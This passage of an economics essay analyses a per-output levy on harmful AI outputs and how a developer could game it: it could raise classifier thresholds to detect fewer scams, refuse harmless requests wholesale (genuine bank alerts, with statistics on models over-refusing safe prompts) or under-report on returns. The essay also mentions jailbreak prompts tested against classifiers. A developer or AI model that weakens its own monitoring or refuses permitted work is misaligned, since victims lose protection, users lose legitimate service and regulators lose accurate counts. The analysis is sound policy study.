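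Under Pigou's rule, that increase is acceptable if the damage really is $1. If the damage is $3, the levy has made things worse, and the day-care centers' experience suggests that repealing it might not restore the developer's earlier caution. A legislature that is unsure of the damage therefore has a reason to keep other penalties in place, so that the developer doesn't assume the levy is the most a scam can cost it.

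## How the charge changes what the developer looks for

A developer that owes money for each harmful output its classifier finds can lower its bill in three ways. It can reduce the harm its model causes, for instance by training the model to recognize requests for scams. It can detect less of that harm, by raising the classifier's threshold or spending less on the classifier. Or it can refuse whole kinds of request that often lead to flagged outputs, including harmless requests such as a bank asking for genuine account notices. The charge rewards all three, though the legislature wants only the first.

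If false alarms are left aside for a moment, the bill is a product of three numbers:

bill = rate × share of harmful outputs found × number of harmful outputs

Halving the share of harmful outputs that the classifiers find lowers the bill exactly as much as halving the number of harmful outputs. The invented developer would have to spend $0.5 million a month to halve its harmful outputs, but almost nothing to move a classifier's threshold so that it finds half as many.

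A developer that finds a smaller share of its harmful outputs also has less reason to prevent them, because the charge it expects to pay for each one is the rate times the share found. The table applies this to the developer's usual prevention costs and a rate of $1 per harmful output found.

| Share found | Harmful outputs left | Tax | Cost of prevention | Developer's total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
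| 90% | 1.1 million | $990,000 | $405,000 | $1,395,000 |
| 50% | 1.5 million | $750,000 | $125,000 | $875,000 |
| 10% | 1.9 million | $190,000 | $5,000 | $195,000 |

With each row down the table, the developer's costs fall and the number of scams rises. A real company would probably stop well short of the bottom row. Lawsuits, damage to its reputation and criminals using up its computing power all give it reasons to look for fraud, but the levy gives it a reason to look less.

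### Moving the threshold

False alarms give the developer even more reason to look less. Suppose the developer pays $1 for every flag, and 1 million of its 1 billion outputs are harmful. Suppose also that raising the classifier's threshold lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 50% and its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%.

| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful outputs produced | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
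| Correct flags | 900,000 | 500,000 |
| False alarms | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Bill at $1 per flag | $1,899,000 | $599,900 |
| Harmful outputs delivered, if the classifier also blocks | 100,000 | 500,000 |

The bill falls by 68%, although the model writes as many scams as before. It would be hard to call this cheating, because about $899,000 of the $1.3 million saved is tax on false alarms, which the developer should never have owed. The classifier's precision also rises from 47% to 83%, so a manager could sincerely describe the change as an improvement in quality.

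Charging for the corrected count helps only if the tax office learns that the classifier's error rates have changed. If it keeps using the old rates, its formula subtracts a million expected false alarms from only 599,900 flags and gives minus 445,000 harmful outputs, so the government would owe the developer $445,000. With the new rates, the formula gives the correct count of 1 million.

The consequences are worse if the same classifier also blocks what it flags and the levy covers every flag, blocked or not, because the levy then weakens an existing safeguard. Delivered harmful outputs rise from 100,000 to 500,000 a month, so strangers lose another $400,000.

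A higher threshold can be the right choice, and this one also lets through 899,100 legitimate outputs that the filter used to block. If each wrongful block costs a user more than about 44 cents, the higher threshold is better overall. Without a levy, the developer would weigh annoyed customers against scams, however imperfectly. The levy adds $1.3 million to one side of that comparison, an amount unrelated to the effects on customers or victims.

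### Why looking can cost more than it saves

Legal scholars found the same problem in corporate crime. A company is usually liable for crimes its employees commit on the job, however hard it tried to prevent them. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that this rule can discourage a company from policing itself. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) extended the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* by comparing liability rules.

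Monitoring affects a company's expected fines in two opposite ways. It deters some employees from committing crimes, so the company is fined for fewer of them. It also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still happen, because they can demand the company's records. For example, prosecutors investigating the securities firm Princeton Newport used its trading records and tapes of its traders' calls.

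In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break the law if their company does not monitor them. Each has a one in five chance of detection, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company is therefore better off not monitoring, whatever the size of the fine, and a larger fine widens the gap.

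Under the levy, a developer that looks harder for harmful outputs pays less only if the number of them falls by a larger factor than the share it finds rises. At $1 per detected output, a developer that finds 20% of 1 million harmful outputs pays $200,000. If it starts finding half of its harmful outputs and uses what it learns to cut the total to 600,000, it pays $300,000.

Even when monitoring reduces the expected fines, the incentive to monitor is too weak. In a second version of the example, monitoring raises the probability of detection to one in three and cuts the number of crimes from five to two. This prevents three crimes but reduces the company's expected fines by only a third of a fine. Economists usually recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, which here is three times the harm of one crime. The company therefore saves only the equivalent of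 one crime's harm by preventing three crimes. Tripling the fine would correct this, but the company would then pay far too much for the remaining crimes, and would produce too little and overspend on other kinds of prevention.

One part of the problem is probably worse for an AI developer than for a brokerage. Some employees behave better when they know somebody is watching, but a model doesn't write fewer scams because a classifier is scoring its outputs. Finding harmful outputs reduces harm only if the developer then acts, for example by blocking the output, banning the user or retraining the model. But a developer has much more control over its model than a brokerage has over its brokers, and one round of retraining can prevent thousands of similar outputs. The developer's incentive to look therefore depends a good deal on how quickly it can fix what it finds.

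Evans, Gilpatric and Liu (2009), in *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring*, study a related conflict in pollution control. A firm pays a tax on the emissions it declares and risks a penalty if an audit reveals more. Declared emissions do less damage than undeclared ones because people can avoid drinking water they know is contaminated. A higher tax makes the firm emit less but also declare a smaller share of its emissions.

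The same trade-off would arise with fake bank messages if declaring them promptly let the bank warn its customers. Suppose the tax office audits half of all developers and charges $4 for each undeclared message it finds. Its audits are equally likely to produce any figure from 50% to 150% of the true number. A developer declares messages up to the point where the tax on one more equals the penalty it expects to avoid by declaring it. At a tax of $1.20 per message, it declares 90% of them, and at $1.60 only 70%. If an undeclared message does $1 of damage and a declared one 50 cents, the higher tax raises the average damage per message from 55 cents to 65 cents. It reduces total damage only if it cuts the number of messages by more than about 15%.

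Evans and colleagues find that the best tax falls as declarations become more valuable. The best tax would be zero if declaring an emission removed all its damage. If declaring did no good, the best tax would be so high that nobody declared anything, and the regulator would rely entirely on audit penalties.

Their model assumes that the firm knows exactly how much it emits, so it is about whether the firm reports honestly. A developer with a poor classifier may not know how many scams its AI model writes. It can honestly file a return that undercounts them, and an auditor who compares the return with the developer's records will find no discrepancy.

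### Where looking harder raises the count

A count can depend strongly on how hard people look, as it does with blood clots after surgery. American health officials publish each hospital's clot rate as a measure of quality, but doctors find many clots only if they order a scan. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) examined Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients discharged from 2,786 hospitals. They ranked the hospitals by how often they scanned patients and divided them into four equal groups.

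The group of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for patients' risk. The group that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality took preventive measures slightly more often than those with the fewest, but they recorded more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8.

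Some of the gap may exist because hospitals whose patients really do get more clots have more reason to scan. But it would be odd if that alone explained why the hospitals that took the most precautions also had the most clots. The study shows that a charge per recorded clot would probably have fallen most heavily on the hospitals that scanned the most, but it doesn't show that any hospital cut back on scans to improve its score.

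The reporting of child abuse material is a closer parallel to AI. American companies must report any they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a national clearinghouse, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the clearinghouse had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the large majority from Amazon. Amazon had found the material by scanning data it had collected to train AI, so its models had not produced it. The company said it preferred to report too much rather than miss cases. If each report had carried a charge, Amazon would have paid by far the most, while a competitor that never scanned its training data would have owed nothing.

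### What hospitals and employers did when counts cost money

In October 2008, Medicare, the American public insurer that mainly covers older people, stopped paying for the treatment of selected infections that patients caught in hospital. It still paid if a patient already had the infection on arrival. Payment therefore depended on the hospitals' own records of which infections patients had when they arrived.

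A study led by the epidemiologist Michael Calderwood covered 65 million Medicare hospital stays from 2007 to 2011. After the change, hospitals marked 91% of recorded catheter-related urinary infections as present on admission, and 82% of bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes inserted into large veins. Calderwood told Infection Control Today that the policy "mostly led to changes in coding practices", though he acknowledged that hospitals might have begun documenting infections more carefully on arrival.

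Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, tried to distinguish careful documentation from miscoding by comparing states that already had strict rules on reporting infections with states that had lax ones. Hospitals in strict states gave better care on most measures and should have been better at spotting infections on arrival, but the differences in reported rates contradicted what better care and detection would produce. The researchers estimate that hospitals had miscoded over 10,000 (18.5%) of the nearly 60,000 "present on admission" infections that Medicare paid for each year, at a cost of $200 million.

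The estimate doesn't measure intent, and it depends on assumptions about how sick the patients were in different states. A federal review of a few hundred medical records found very little miscoding. A much smaller review at the University of Michigan found a great deal, and its explanation is the most relevant to classifiers. Hospital coders had identified no catheter-related urinary infections, while physicians who read the same records found 36, including 28 that patients had caught in the hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital-acquired conditions*. Often only the nurses' notes mentioned the catheter, and the rules didn't let coders use those notes, so they could reach a count of zero without lying.

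Medicare's policy may also have failed because the penalty was too small to change anyone's behavior. *Medicare's policy not to pay for treating hospital-acquired conditions* (2009) used California data to estimate that the policy would reduce payments by only 0.001%. However, a study of 867,584 Medicare patients, summarized by OR Manager (2017), linked the policy to declines in some complications at hospitals that depended more on Medicare, though only in some groups of hospitals. Bastani and colleagues worry about the larger penalties that Medicare introduced in 2014, since they gave hospitals with many infections more to gain by recording them as acquired elsewhere.

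Employers face a similar charge under experience rating, which bases their insurance premiums partly on their workers' past injury claims. The evidence here is more encouraging for the levy. In *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) followed 14,757 Californian employers whose claims record had gone from better than average for their industry to worse, which usually raised their premiums. The study compared these employers with 226,177 other rated employers, leaving out the bad year that had caused the change. In the first year, claims fell by 3% more among employers whose record had worsened than among the others, and by the third year they had fallen by 8% more.

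A fall in claims could mean fewer injuries or fewer reports of them. The California researchers didn't examine this in depth, but they note that claims involving lost work time, which are harder to suppress, fell even more, by 11% by the third year. This suggests that at least some of the fall came from fewer injuries. They also found a 17% fall among employers that had just come under experience rating, but it was not statistically significant.

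Research in Ontario is less encouraging. In *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013) studied 21,558 firms before and after a 2004 change that tied premiums more closely to claims. Most claim rates fell after the change, but they were already falling, and the uneven pattern suggested that firms may have concentrated on managing claims and costs. The Institute for Work & Health (2012) reported that experience rating in the province seemed to focus employers on what happens after an accident instead of on prevention.

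Outright pressure on workers exists but appears to be a minor part of the gap. *Nature and extent of claim suppression in B.C.'s workers' compensation system* (Institute for Work & Health, 2021) drew on a survey of 699 people in British Columbia who had been injured or made ill by their work. Between 3.7% and 13% had an employer who tried to discourage a claim, and the lower figure is more likely. Of those who missed at least two days of work, 54% never claimed. Among these non-claimants, 40% didn't know they were entitled to claim or how to do it, and 36% thought it wasn't worth the time or had their wages paid in some other way. Only 14% mentioned pressure, including from colleagues who feared losing a bonus.

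These figures matter for a levy because an undercount can happen without anyone conspiring to produce it. An employer whose premiums rise with claims has little reason to explain the claims procedure to its staff. Similarly, a developer that pays for each output it flags has little reason to fund a better classifier. An auditor can look for a manager who threatened an injured worker, but would have trouble identifying a classifier that the developer could have built and didn't.

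Companies already consider their finances when they set thresholds. In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta banned advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. Below that level, Meta charged suspected scammers higher advertising rates to discourage them. Meta said the documents gave a selective view of its efforts. If the systems' estimates were accurate, 90% of the advertisers scored at 90% certainty would have been scammers, but all of them could have kept buying advertisements. Meta did not choose this threshold because of a tax, and wrongly banning an honest business does real damage. But the case shows that a defensible threshold can leave a lot of fraud in place when the company choosing it earns money from the doubtful cases.

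### Refusing more requests

A developer that can't search less for harmful outputs can still reduce its tax by refusing requests whose outputs its classifier might flag. Suppose it earns 1 cent from each output, and banks use its model to write a million genuine account alerts a month. The classifier wrongly flags 2% of them. At $1 per flag, the developer pays $20,000 in tax to earn $10,000, so it does better to refuse all one million requests, even though this prevents no scams because the alerts are genuine.

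The corrected count makes little difference here, because its refund covers only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless outputs and these alerts produce 20. The developer would still owe about $21,000 for them. If each output brings in 1 cent, the developer loses money on any group of customers that has more than about one request in 100 flagged. People who paste in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam, whom a levy on fraud should protect, might well be such a group.

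Models were refusing harmless requests long before anyone proposed taxing harmful outputs. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, running with its default instructions, fully refused 38% of them. Developers have since become much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters against prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The filters cut the share of these prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

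That tradeoff is good when the harm is a weapon of mass destruction, the main concern of that work. For the invented developer, though, 0.38% of a billion outputs is 3.8 million extra refusals a month, nearly four for every harmful output its model writes. Whether they are worth it depends on how much a refusal hurts the user. The developer will tend to underestimate this, because it loses only revenue when it refuses a request.

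If the tax fell only on truly harmful outputs, it would not encourage over-refusal, because the developer would save nothing by refusing an honest request. The incentive comes from taxing false alarms, so it grows as the classifier's threshold falls. A law that forces the developer to lower the threshold will therefore push it toward refusing more, unless the tax excludes false alarms.

### Keeping the search separate from the bill

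An obvious fix is to use one classifier for blocking and another for counting, as Pinterest does. Suppose the hypothetical developer's filter blocks 90% of its million scams, and a separate measuring classifier finds 90% of the 100,000 that get through. At $1 for each scam found, the developer owes $90,000. If it loosens the filter so that 500,000 get through, it owes $450,000, so the levy now gives it a reason to keep the filter strict.

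This works only if the measuring classifier catches what the filter misses. Messages that fool one classifier tend to fool another trained on the same examples, and a measuring classifier that found only 10% of the missed scams would cut the first bill to $10,000. The developer would still gain by neglecting the measuring classifier. And if that classifier were better than the filter, the developer should use it for blocking, and it would then no longer be a separate measure.

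Giving the filtering to different companies creates its own risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. If the law sets a weak safety minimum for the specialist alone, the builder can spend less on safety because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The finished product can end up less safe than with no rule. This happens because the builder shifts effort to the specialist, not because a count is distorted, but it is still a reason to keep the charge on the developer even if its business customers run their own filters.

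A regulator could instead fix the threshold by law, but the developer could get around it by rescaling the scores, which have no natural unit. If the threshold were 0.5, the developer could square every score before applying it. A message that scored 0.7 would then score 0.49 and go unflagged, although the classifier would rank every message exactly as before. If the regulator fixed the share of outputs flagged instead, a charge per flag would collect the same amount every month no matter what the model wrote.

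It makes more sense to set a performance standard, such as requiring the classifier to catch 90% of a set of scams that the regulator keeps secret. Arlen and Kraakman would call this a duty-based rule, under which a company that polices itself properly escapes liability. Such a rule removes the penalty for looking for harmful outputs, provided that courts or officials can define proper policing. Arlen and Kraakman expect this to be easier for equipment, such as cameras, than for human effort. A required test score resembles equipment, but the work of noticing new kinds of scams, which no test set contains yet, is closer to human effort.

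A duty alone would also give a developer that met the standard no reason to prevent the remaining scams, since it would pay nothing for them. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favor high penalties that are reduced for companies that meet their duties to monitor and report, but that never fall below the harm divided by the probability of detection. With 90% sensitivity, the reduced rate would be $1.11 for each harmful output that reviewers confirmed. A developer that let its sensitivity slip to 50% would have to pay more than $2 for each one. Otherwise, it would still save money by looking less.

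Paying the developer a reward for each harmful output it finds would be riskier. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a company that can earn money by reporting its own wrongs may encourage them. A reward per flag would also pay for false alarms. A discount avoids the worst of these problems if it applies only to confirmed outputs and is always smaller than the charge, so that the developer still pays something for every scam. With either form of credit, the office would need to know the classifier's sensitivity on real traffic, which it can't learn from the developer's own flags.

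The remaining option is to leave the developer's flags out of the bill and base it on a random sample that outsiders draw and label. In the formula, the share found then no longer depends on the developer, so the developer can lower its bill only by reducing harm. Arlen and Kraakman find that an ordinary charge works well for measures that reduce wrongdoing without changing the company's chance of having to pay, such as tighter controls on cash, and badly for measures that raise that chance. A classifier whose flags don't affect the tax is the first kind of measure. The developer would gain from building the best classifier it could, because every scam it found and stopped would lower the bill.

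The developer would still have a reason to avoid looking, because flags would be company records that a prosecutor, or a fraud victim suing the developer, could use to show what it knew. American states faced the same problem with factories that inspected their own pollution. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had passed some form of privilege for environmental audits, and some excused violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected by itself. Arlen and Kraakman thought these laws were poorly designed because the laws did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

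## Making the developer report what it finds

A developer that has counted its harmful outputs still has to report the count on its tax return, and it pays less tax if it reports too few. Suppose the invented developer knows exactly how many fake bank messages its model writes each month. The tax office sees only the return unless it conducts an audit, which reveals the true number. Economists who studied the same situation with factories that report their own pollution found that, under certain conditions, a false return reduces government revenue but doesn't increase pollution.

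### Why a false return can leave the harm unchanged

If a firm declares any of its pollution, it keeps cutting until cutting one more unit would cost as much as the tax on that unit, whatever the chance of an audit. Jon Harford derived this result in *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes* (1978) and extended it in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (1987).

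Suppose the charge is $1 per harmful output. If an audit reveals under-reporting, the developer pays the missing charge plus a fine:

fine = ½ × $0.00003 × (undeclared outputs)²

The fine is proportional to the square of the number of outputs hidden, so it grows faster than that number. Hiding 100,000 outputs brings a fine of $150,000, and hiding 200,000 brings one of $600,000. Hiding one more output adds $0.00003 times the number already hidden.

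The developer chooses how many harmful outputs to produce and how many to declare, and it wants the lowest expected total of prevention costs, tax and fines. It stops preventing harmful outputs when the next one would cost as much to prevent as to hide:

cost of preventing one more = audit chance × ($1 + $0.00003 × undeclared outputs)

It also stops hiding outputs when hiding the next one would cost as much as declaring it:

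$1 = audit chance × ($1 + $0.00003 × undeclared outputs)

The right-hand sides are the same, so preventing one more output must cost $1, whatever the audit chance and the fine. For the invented developer, this happens when 1 million harmful outputs remain, the same number as under an honest return.

| Chance of an audit | Harmful outputs produced | Declared | Owed if audited | Average monthly revenue |
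| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 967,000 | $50,000 | $992,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | $1.65 million | $865,000 |
| 2% | 1,240,000 | 0 | $24.2 million | $484,000 |
| None | 2,000,000 | 0 | – | $0 |

At a 10% audit chance, the developer hides 300,000 outputs. If it hid one more and was audited, it would owe another $10, made up of the unpaid $1 charge and $9 in fines. The expected cost is therefore $1, the same as the charge it would avoid, so it gains nothing by hiding more. If its model writes one more scam, its cheapest option is to declare it and pay $1. Raising the audit chance to 50% makes the developer's return more accurate and brings in another $127,000 a month, but prevents no scams.

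The result fails at a 2% audit chance because the developer runs out of outputs to hide. Even with a million hidden, hiding one more adds only 62 cents to its expected penalty, less than the $1 charge for declaring it, so the developer declares nothing. Each additional scam then costs it the expected penalty instead of the $1 charge, and it stops preventing scams when about 1.24 million remain. Raising the audit chance reduces scams until the chance reaches about 3.2%. Beyond that, it only makes the developer's returns more honest.

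Sandmo's *Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance* (2002) shows that a firm facing a flat fine per undeclared unit declares everything or nothing. If the fine were $4 per output on top of the unpaid charge, with a 10% chance of an audit, hiding an output would cost 50 cents on average. The developer would declare nothing and leave 1.5 million scams. It also declared nothing in the opening example, where hiding an output always cost 10 cents.

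When the result holds, companies' attitudes to risk and beliefs about the chance of an audit don't affect how much harm they prevent. Sandmo finds that a cautious firm declares more than a bold one, but both cut pollution to the same point. All the companies prevent harm up to the same cost per unit, so the total reduction costs no more than it would with honest returns. A tax-free allowance wouldn't change this either. Harford treats a tax as a fine for exceeding a limit of zero, and shows that raising the limit doesn't change how much a firm pollutes as long as it declares more than the limit. If the first 200,000 scams were untaxed, the developer would pay $200,000 less and still produce 1 million.

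In Harford's model, as in Evans and colleagues', a higher charge makes firms pollute less but also report less honestly. Suppose the office keeps the audit chance at 10% but raises the charge to $1.50. The developer halves its scams to 500,000 but declares only 50,000 of them. Anyone who judged the levy by the returns would think scams had fallen by 93%.

### When audits do change the harm

Harford notes Martin's 1984 finding that the result fails if the chance of a penalty depends on the proportion of its pollution that a firm hides rather than the amount.

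Suppose the chance of detection equals the share of outputs hidden, and each hidden output costs the developer $2 if detected, including the unpaid tax. The developer pays least by hiding a quarter of its outputs. It then pays an average of 75 cents per scam in declared tax and 12.5 cents in expected penalties (25% × 25% × $2). Each scam therefore costs it 87.5 cents instead of $1, and it leaves 1.125 million scams. If the cost per detected output were $5, it would hide a tenth and leave 1.05 million, so a harsher penalty does reduce harm in this case. Each additional scam that the model writes and the developer declares lowers the share hidden, and with it the chance that the hidden ones are detected.

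Sandmo considers what might prompt inspectors to audit a firm. If they respond to visible signs of pollution, such as dead fish, each extra unit of pollution makes an audit more likely, so the firm's effective tax rate is higher than the stated one. If they mainly respond to suspiciously low reports, the effective rate is lower. If they respond only to the gap between actual and reported pollution, the two rates are equal. For a levy on scams, the visible sign might be complaints from banks, and audits prompted by those complaints would push developers to prevent more scams than the levy alone would.

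### Which developers to audit

Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2006), in *Optimal enforcement policy and firms' emissions and compliance with environmental taxes*, study how an agency with a limited budget should audit firms if it wants to minimize pollution and doesn't care about revenue. They find that, unless its budget is very large, the agency should never audit a firm enough to make it declare any emissions.

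Suppose the office oversees two developers like the invented one and can manage a combined audit chance of 6.4%. If it uses the full 6.4% on one developer, that developer produces 1 million scams and declares about half of them, while the other produces 2 million. If it gives each a 3.2% chance, both produce about 1 million and declare none. The second plan prevents a million more scams, although every return is false.

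Harford thought it irrational to set penalties so low that a tax collected nothing. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo reply that this can be the best use of a limited budget if the goal is a cleaner environment. It would be hard to defend in public for a levy on AI, because the office would collect no regular tax and would occasionally send a developer a bill for $16 million. The hypothetical developer takes in $10 million a month at 1 cent per output, so it might not be able to pay.

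Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo also allow for audits that sometimes fail to establish the truth. A firm responds only to the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If audits of one developer succeed half the time, the office must audit it twice as often as a developer whose audits always succeed to get the same effect. The agency should therefore begin with firms whose pollution is easy to prove and with those that gain least from polluting, which respond most to the threat of an audit. It should not audit the hardest cases, even though they pollute the most.

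Such a policy would give AI developers a bad incentive if they knew about it. A company that kept complete logs would be easy to audit and would be audited first, while one that deleted its logs after a week might avoid an audit. In the economic model, firms can't choose how easy they are to audit. A levy would therefore need separate rules on record keeping, with penalties for missing logs.

The office might also gain something by comparing all the returns before deciding how heavily to audit each kind. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who misstate their circumstances to get a benefit. It finds that, under certain conditions, adjusting audit rates to the overall pattern of reports has no advantage over fixing the rates in advance. One condition is that no single person's report can shift the pattern. That is reasonable for welfare claims but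 not for an industry with a handful of large developers, so the finding may not apply to them.

### Whether to levy a charge that developers evade

Stranlund (2010), in *Should We Impose Emissions Taxes That Firms Evade?*, objects that most of this literature assumes that firms cheat without asking whether a government should allow it. Stranlund proposes a flat penalty per undeclared unit, set so that the penalty times the chance of having to pay it equals the tax. With a $1 charge and a 10% audit chance, the penalty would be $10 per undeclared output, including the unpaid charge.

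Under this rule, the hypothetical developer gains nothing by hiding even one output. The squared fine always leaves it a reason to hide some, because the first few hidden outputs carry almost no fine. The government can also apply Stranlund's rule without knowing what prevention costs the developer. If everyone complies, the government spends nothing on imposing penalties and defending them in court.

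Stranlund finds only a few cases in which tolerating some evasion might let the office audit less: when audits can respond to outside signs of a firm's pollution, when courts are more likely to punish larger violations, or when managers are averse to risk. Even then, tolerating evasion is worthwhile only if the savings on audits exceed the cost of punishing firms. Uncertain penalties make it more expensive to get honest returns. If a court upheld only half the penalties, the office would have to double either the $10 or the audit rate to keep returns honest. This is a reason to write automatic penalties into the law.

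The rule assumes that a firm tells the truth when honesty and lying cost the same. Das and colleagues assume instead that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the auditor. A careful legislature would follow them and set the penalty a little above $10. In theory the increase costs little, because a developer that declares everything never pays the penalty.

### Offering a lower penalty for coming forward

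Some violations, such as releasing a model with its fraud filter switched off, are single events rather than outputs to be counted. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a government can encourage people to report such acts without making the acts more attractive. People who report themselves pay the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance that they would have been caught, and the government doesn't investigate them further.

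Suppose there are 100 developers, the office audits a random 10% of them, and the penalty for releasing a model without a filter is $10 million, so the expected penalty is $1 million. Now the office offers to accept $1 million from any developer that comes forward. The expected cost of releasing an unfiltered model stays the same, so the offer doesn't encourage it. If 40 developers have released one and all of them come forward, the office needs only 6 audits instead of 10 to keep the same 10% risk for the other 60. The 40 also no longer risk a $10 million penalty, which makes them better off if they dislike risk.

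If the office charged much less than $1 million for a confessed violation, the violation would become cheaper for the developer. In the basic model, the best charge is somewhat below the harm done, because deterring the last few violations requires audits that cost more than they are worth.

Kaplow and Shavell extend the scheme to acts of differing severity. People who report doing nothing wrong should face the highest chance of an audit, and those who report the most harmful acts should face none. A tax office that followed this advice would be most likely to audit a developer that reported no harmful outputs. Investigating the companies that report the most scams, which is the usual instinct, would teach developers to report fewer.

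### What people do in the laboratory

Two groups of researchers have tested these ideas with volunteers who chose both how much harm to do and how much to report. Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021), in *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, ran an online experiment with 131 people, mostly students in France. In each round, participants in groups of three chose an activity level from 0 to 100. They paid a fee of 2.5 for each unit they reported and a penalty of 3 for each hidden unit that an audit found.

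When one person in three was audited at random, hiding a unit cost an average of 1, so a purely selfish participant should have reported nothing and chosen a harmful activity level of 90. Full compliance would have lowered that level to 75. Participants chose about 90 but reported about 26 units, even though the report slider started at the most profitable setting and they had to move it to be more honest. Their honesty raised the fees they paid without reducing the harmful activity.

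Goeschl and colleagues also tried making audits less likely for participants who reported more than the others in their group. Average reports rose to 68 units when participants couldn't see each other's activity and to 56 when they could. Activity fell clearly only when it was visible, to about 84 units, because participants could anticipate how their choices would affect what the others reported.

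*Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) tested stronger enforcement on 120 American students in groups of five. The fine rose faster than the amount hidden, as in Harford's model. In some groups, the computer audited two members at random. In others, it roughly estimated each member's output and audited the two with the largest gaps between estimate and report. In theory, every student should have produced 30 units under either system, and only the reports should have differed.

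Participants who faced targeted audits hid only about a third as much as those who faced random ones, a larger difference than predicted, even though the computer's estimates could be wrong by up to 17 units. But output was also modestly higher under random audits. Over the 25 rounds, more and more participants under random audits hid everything they could. In 243 of 311 such cases, they also chose the maximum output of 40. This was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it earned less than a third of the expected profit from the best false report.

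Harford's result depends on firms treating what they do and what they declare as separate decisions. Some of these students apparently stopped restraining their output once they had given up on reporting honestly. A developer with a tax department would probably calculate better, but the experiment suggests that a tax office shouldn't assume false returns are harmless. Shaming participants by showing them each other's photographs, together with the true output of anyone audited, made no significant difference to output or honesty.

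### When a classifier does the counting

The theory so far assumes that the developer knows how much harm it does. In practice it only has an estimate, but random errors in that estimate need not matter much. Under the squared fine, the penalty for hiding one more output rises linearly with the number hidden, so errors in either direction average out. A developer that means to hide 300,000 outputs but might be off by 50,000 either way still faces an expected cost of $1 for hiding another.

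The developer's tax return must include an estimate of all its harmful outputs, even those its classifier missed. If the developer has to declare only the outputs it has found, it can lower its tax bill by not looking for more. An audit of its honesty wouldn't help, because the return would be truthful.

Harford's result also needs an audit that reveals the true number. The office can make up for occasional audit failures with more audits, but not for a blind spot. Suppose every audit uses a classifier that detects only 60% of the scams, and the developer knows this. The developer will never declare more than that 60%, so an extra scam costs it 60 cents however often the office audits. It leaves 1.4 million scams. More audits would make it declare nearly all of the 840,000 that an audit can find, and none of the rest. If the office knew the size of the blind spot, it could raise the charge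 to $1.67, but it can't learn the size from audits that use the same classifier.

An audit might prove a return false without establishing the right number, for instance by showing that someone had edited the logs. Das and colleagues allow for this weaker audit, with penalties that depend on what a person reported instead of the truth. The simplest version for a levy is a fixed penalty for any false return. A developer willing to risk that penalty has no reason to hide only a little, or to prevent any scams. An honest return costs the invented developer $1.5 million a month in tax and prevention, so at a 10% audit chance, any fixed penalty below $15 million would lead it to declare no scams and produce 2 million.

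The developer can also lie in more than one way, such as by leaving a product out of the return or labeling real scams as training material for bank staff. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model people who can fake information to get a favorable decision from a classifier, and an institution that sets a separate checking rate for each kind of information. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets. With a 5% chance of detection, the lie costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. At 40%, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential unless another lie would cost less. Similarly, checking a developer's logs closely would do little if the developer could easily reclassify the scams.

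The hardest assumption to meet is that the office can tell under-reporting from honest error. Suppose the developer knows that the true number of harmful outputs is 1 million, and the office audits by labeling a sample, which gives an estimate within 10% of the truth 95 times in 100. The estimate will be too high half the time, and the developer will then appear to have under-reported even if its return was exact.

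This undermines Stranlund's $10 penalty. If the developer declares every output, it pays $1 for the last one, which saves it $10 only if an audit takes place and comes out high. The chance of that is 5%, so the expected saving is 50 cents and the developer does better to declare less. Doubling the penalty to $20 would make an exact return the best choice again, but the developer would then owe an average of about $400,000 per audit from sampling error alone. The number of scams would stay close to 1 million in either case, since a developer that declares an extra scam still pays about $1 for it.

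To remedy this, the office could ignore small discrepancies. If it disregards gaps of up to 100,000 outputs, the developer will declare 100,000 fewer and save $100,000 a month, but an extra scam will still cost it $1. If it disregards gaps of up to 10%, the developer can leave a tenth of any extra scams off its return. The effective charge then falls to 90 cents per scam and the number of scams rises to 1.1 million, for much the same reason as in Martin's exception. Statisticians usually express a margin of error as a percentage, so the legislature would have to convert that percentage to a fixed number of outputs.

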